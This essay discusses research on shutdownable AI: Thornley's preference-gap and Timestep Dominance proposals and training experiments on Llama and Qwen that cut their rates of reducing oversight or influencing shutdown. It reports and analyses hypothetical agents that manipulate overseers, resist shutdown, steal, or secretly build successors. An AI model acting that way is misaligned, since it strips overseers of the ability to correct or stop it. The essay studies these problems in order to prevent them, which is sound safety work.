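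These scores don't quite establish that the systems have gaps in their preferences. An agent could instead value the share of the available coins that it collects, and be indifferent between the best short run and the best long one because both score 100 per cent. But this agent would score the same two-coin run at 100 per cent in a grid where it could get at most two coins and 50 per cent in one where it could get four. Thornley's theorem excludes preferences that depend on the other options in this way. Either gaps or this kind of indifference may be enough to get an AI to accept shutdown.

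A more important question is whether the models will give something up to change when they shut down. Cullen and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-3B 100 prompts in which it could reduce oversight by influencing a human overseer. The conventionally trained model did so 91 per cent of the time, and the model trained with the new reward 47 per cent. This is a large drop, but a model that had learned to answer everything at random would also score about 50 per cent.

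The June version has a better test, in which the model could make a later shutdown more likely on 500 prompts. As with blocking the button, this trade raised its expected score but lowered its score for each possible shutdown time. Training cut Qwen's average probability of making the trade from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. Random answers can't explain this, since both models ended up well below 0.5. The share of prompts on which making the trade was the most likely answer fell from 59 per cent to under 1 per cent for Qwen, and from 53 per cent to zero for Llama.

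An agent that fully satisfied the principle would never pay. If Qwen sampled its answers according to the probabilities it assigned them, it would still pay about 30% of the time.

The researchers also tested the models when influencing shutdown would improve their scores or leave them unchanged. Qwen behaved roughly as the theory predicts. It favoured influencing shutdown when this improved its score for each shutdown time, and was close to indifferent when its scores stayed the same. Llama was reluctant even when influencing shutdown was better in every respect, so it may have learned a cruder rule against interfering. Both are small models answering multiple-choice questions, and the researchers plan to test agents that carry out tasks on computers and websites.

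### Whether the agent would be useful

Thornley argues that an agent can ignore its chances of survival and still plan ahead. He gives the example of a choice between spending, which yields 1 unit of utility now and nothing later, and investing, which yields nothing now and 10 units in every later period. Spending is better only if shutdown comes immediately afterwards, so Timestep Dominance doesn't settle the choice, and the agent can follow another principle and invest. The agent can also take care crossing the road, because being hit by a car isn't shutdown. A robot disabled by a car is still on a trajectory of the same length, but with fewer coins.

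Recklessness is a more serious problem. Suppose a money-making agent can work honestly for $1 today or steal $2. People will probably shut it down if it steals, and probably won't if it works. No matter when shutdown comes, the agent has a dollar more if it stole, so it steals.

Thornley argues that any agent that accepts shutdown must be reckless in this way. Suppose people are about to shut the agent down, and it can either carry on and make $2 today or spend part of the day disabling the shutdown button and make $1. An agent that accepts shutdown has to carry on. But carrying on and disabling the button lead to the same money and shutdown times as stealing and honest work, respectively, so an agent that cares only about money can't treat the two cases differently.

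His remedy is to shut the agent down after the theft and retrain it to care about not stealing. This could work well for thefts of a few dollars, but it is less reassuring if one reckless act could do irreversible damage.

### Whether the gaps would last

Thornley had conceded that an agent has little reason to resist having a gap in its preferences filled. In *The Shutdown Problem* he suggests that Timestep Dominance could give it such a reason. Rewriting its preferences would use some of the agent's resources, and a new preference between early and late shutdown wouldn't improve its results for any given shutdown time, so the agent would prefer to leave its gaps alone. Thornley's gaps also fit Petersen's limit on how many can close, since trajectories of each length form a separate class.

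But this reply covers only changes that the agent makes to itself. Developers could accidentally close the gaps in the agent's preferences by training it further with a conventional reward. The conventionally trained grid agents scored zero on neutrality, so such a reward can easily make an agent choose one length consistently.

A reviewer in the comments on *The Shutdown Problem* doubted that training could instil the principle. The reviewer argued that the agent would have to generalize from toy environments to the whole world, and that developers who could achieve this could train an AI to be honest instead. Thornley replied that his principles are easier to teach than honesty because developers can see how long a run lasted, and so can reward the right behaviour accurately. He added that the rule is simple and that developers can start teaching it before the agent has any goals to hide.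 The reviewer wasn't persuaded that the rule would be simple for an AI to learn, and doubted that even selective breeding could instil it in humans.

The reviewer also described an AI that wants paperclips and secretly builds a successor to make more of them. People would fight the successor if they knew about it, so secrecy helps the AI even if nobody shuts it down before it finishes. Timestep Dominance therefore doesn't forbid the secrecy. Thornley called this a nice point but answered that if an AI acts openly and people still don't shut it down, they are probably more cooperative than it had thought, which makes acting openly look better. A 2026 reply about AIs that create other AIs, posted with *Towards shutdownable agents*, concedes that POST by itself gives no guarantees here. It adds that an AI's exact copies would share its neutrality, and that hiding them just to avoid an early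 shutdown wouldn't be worthwhile.

An agent could also prevent shutdown without trying to. In Thornley's example, a robot builds a lemonade stand in the best spot for customers, which happens to be on top of the shutdown button. He is optimistic about such cases because the robot isn't working against the people who want to reach the button.

Thornley also lists the problem of "managing the news", in which an agent arranges for people to press the shutdown button in some circumstances and not in others. He thought Timestep Dominance wouldn't compel an agent to do this if it cost resources. That seems right for an agent that chooses after it knows its circumstances, but not for one that plans ahead.

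Suppose a robot will face one of three equally likely situations. In the first, it shuts down early with 10 coins. In the second, it shuts down late with none. In the third, it is about to shut down early with 4 coins, but can spend one to delay the shutdown and finish late with 3. If it plans not to pay, it averages 7 coins when shutdown is early and none when it is late. If it plans to pay, the averages are 10 and 1.5. Both are higher, so Timestep Dominance favours the plan to pay, even though paying loses the robot a coin and delays its shutdown. In the usual defence of preference gaps against money pumps, the agent chooses a whole plan in advance and sticks to it, which here would lead the robot to resist shutdown.
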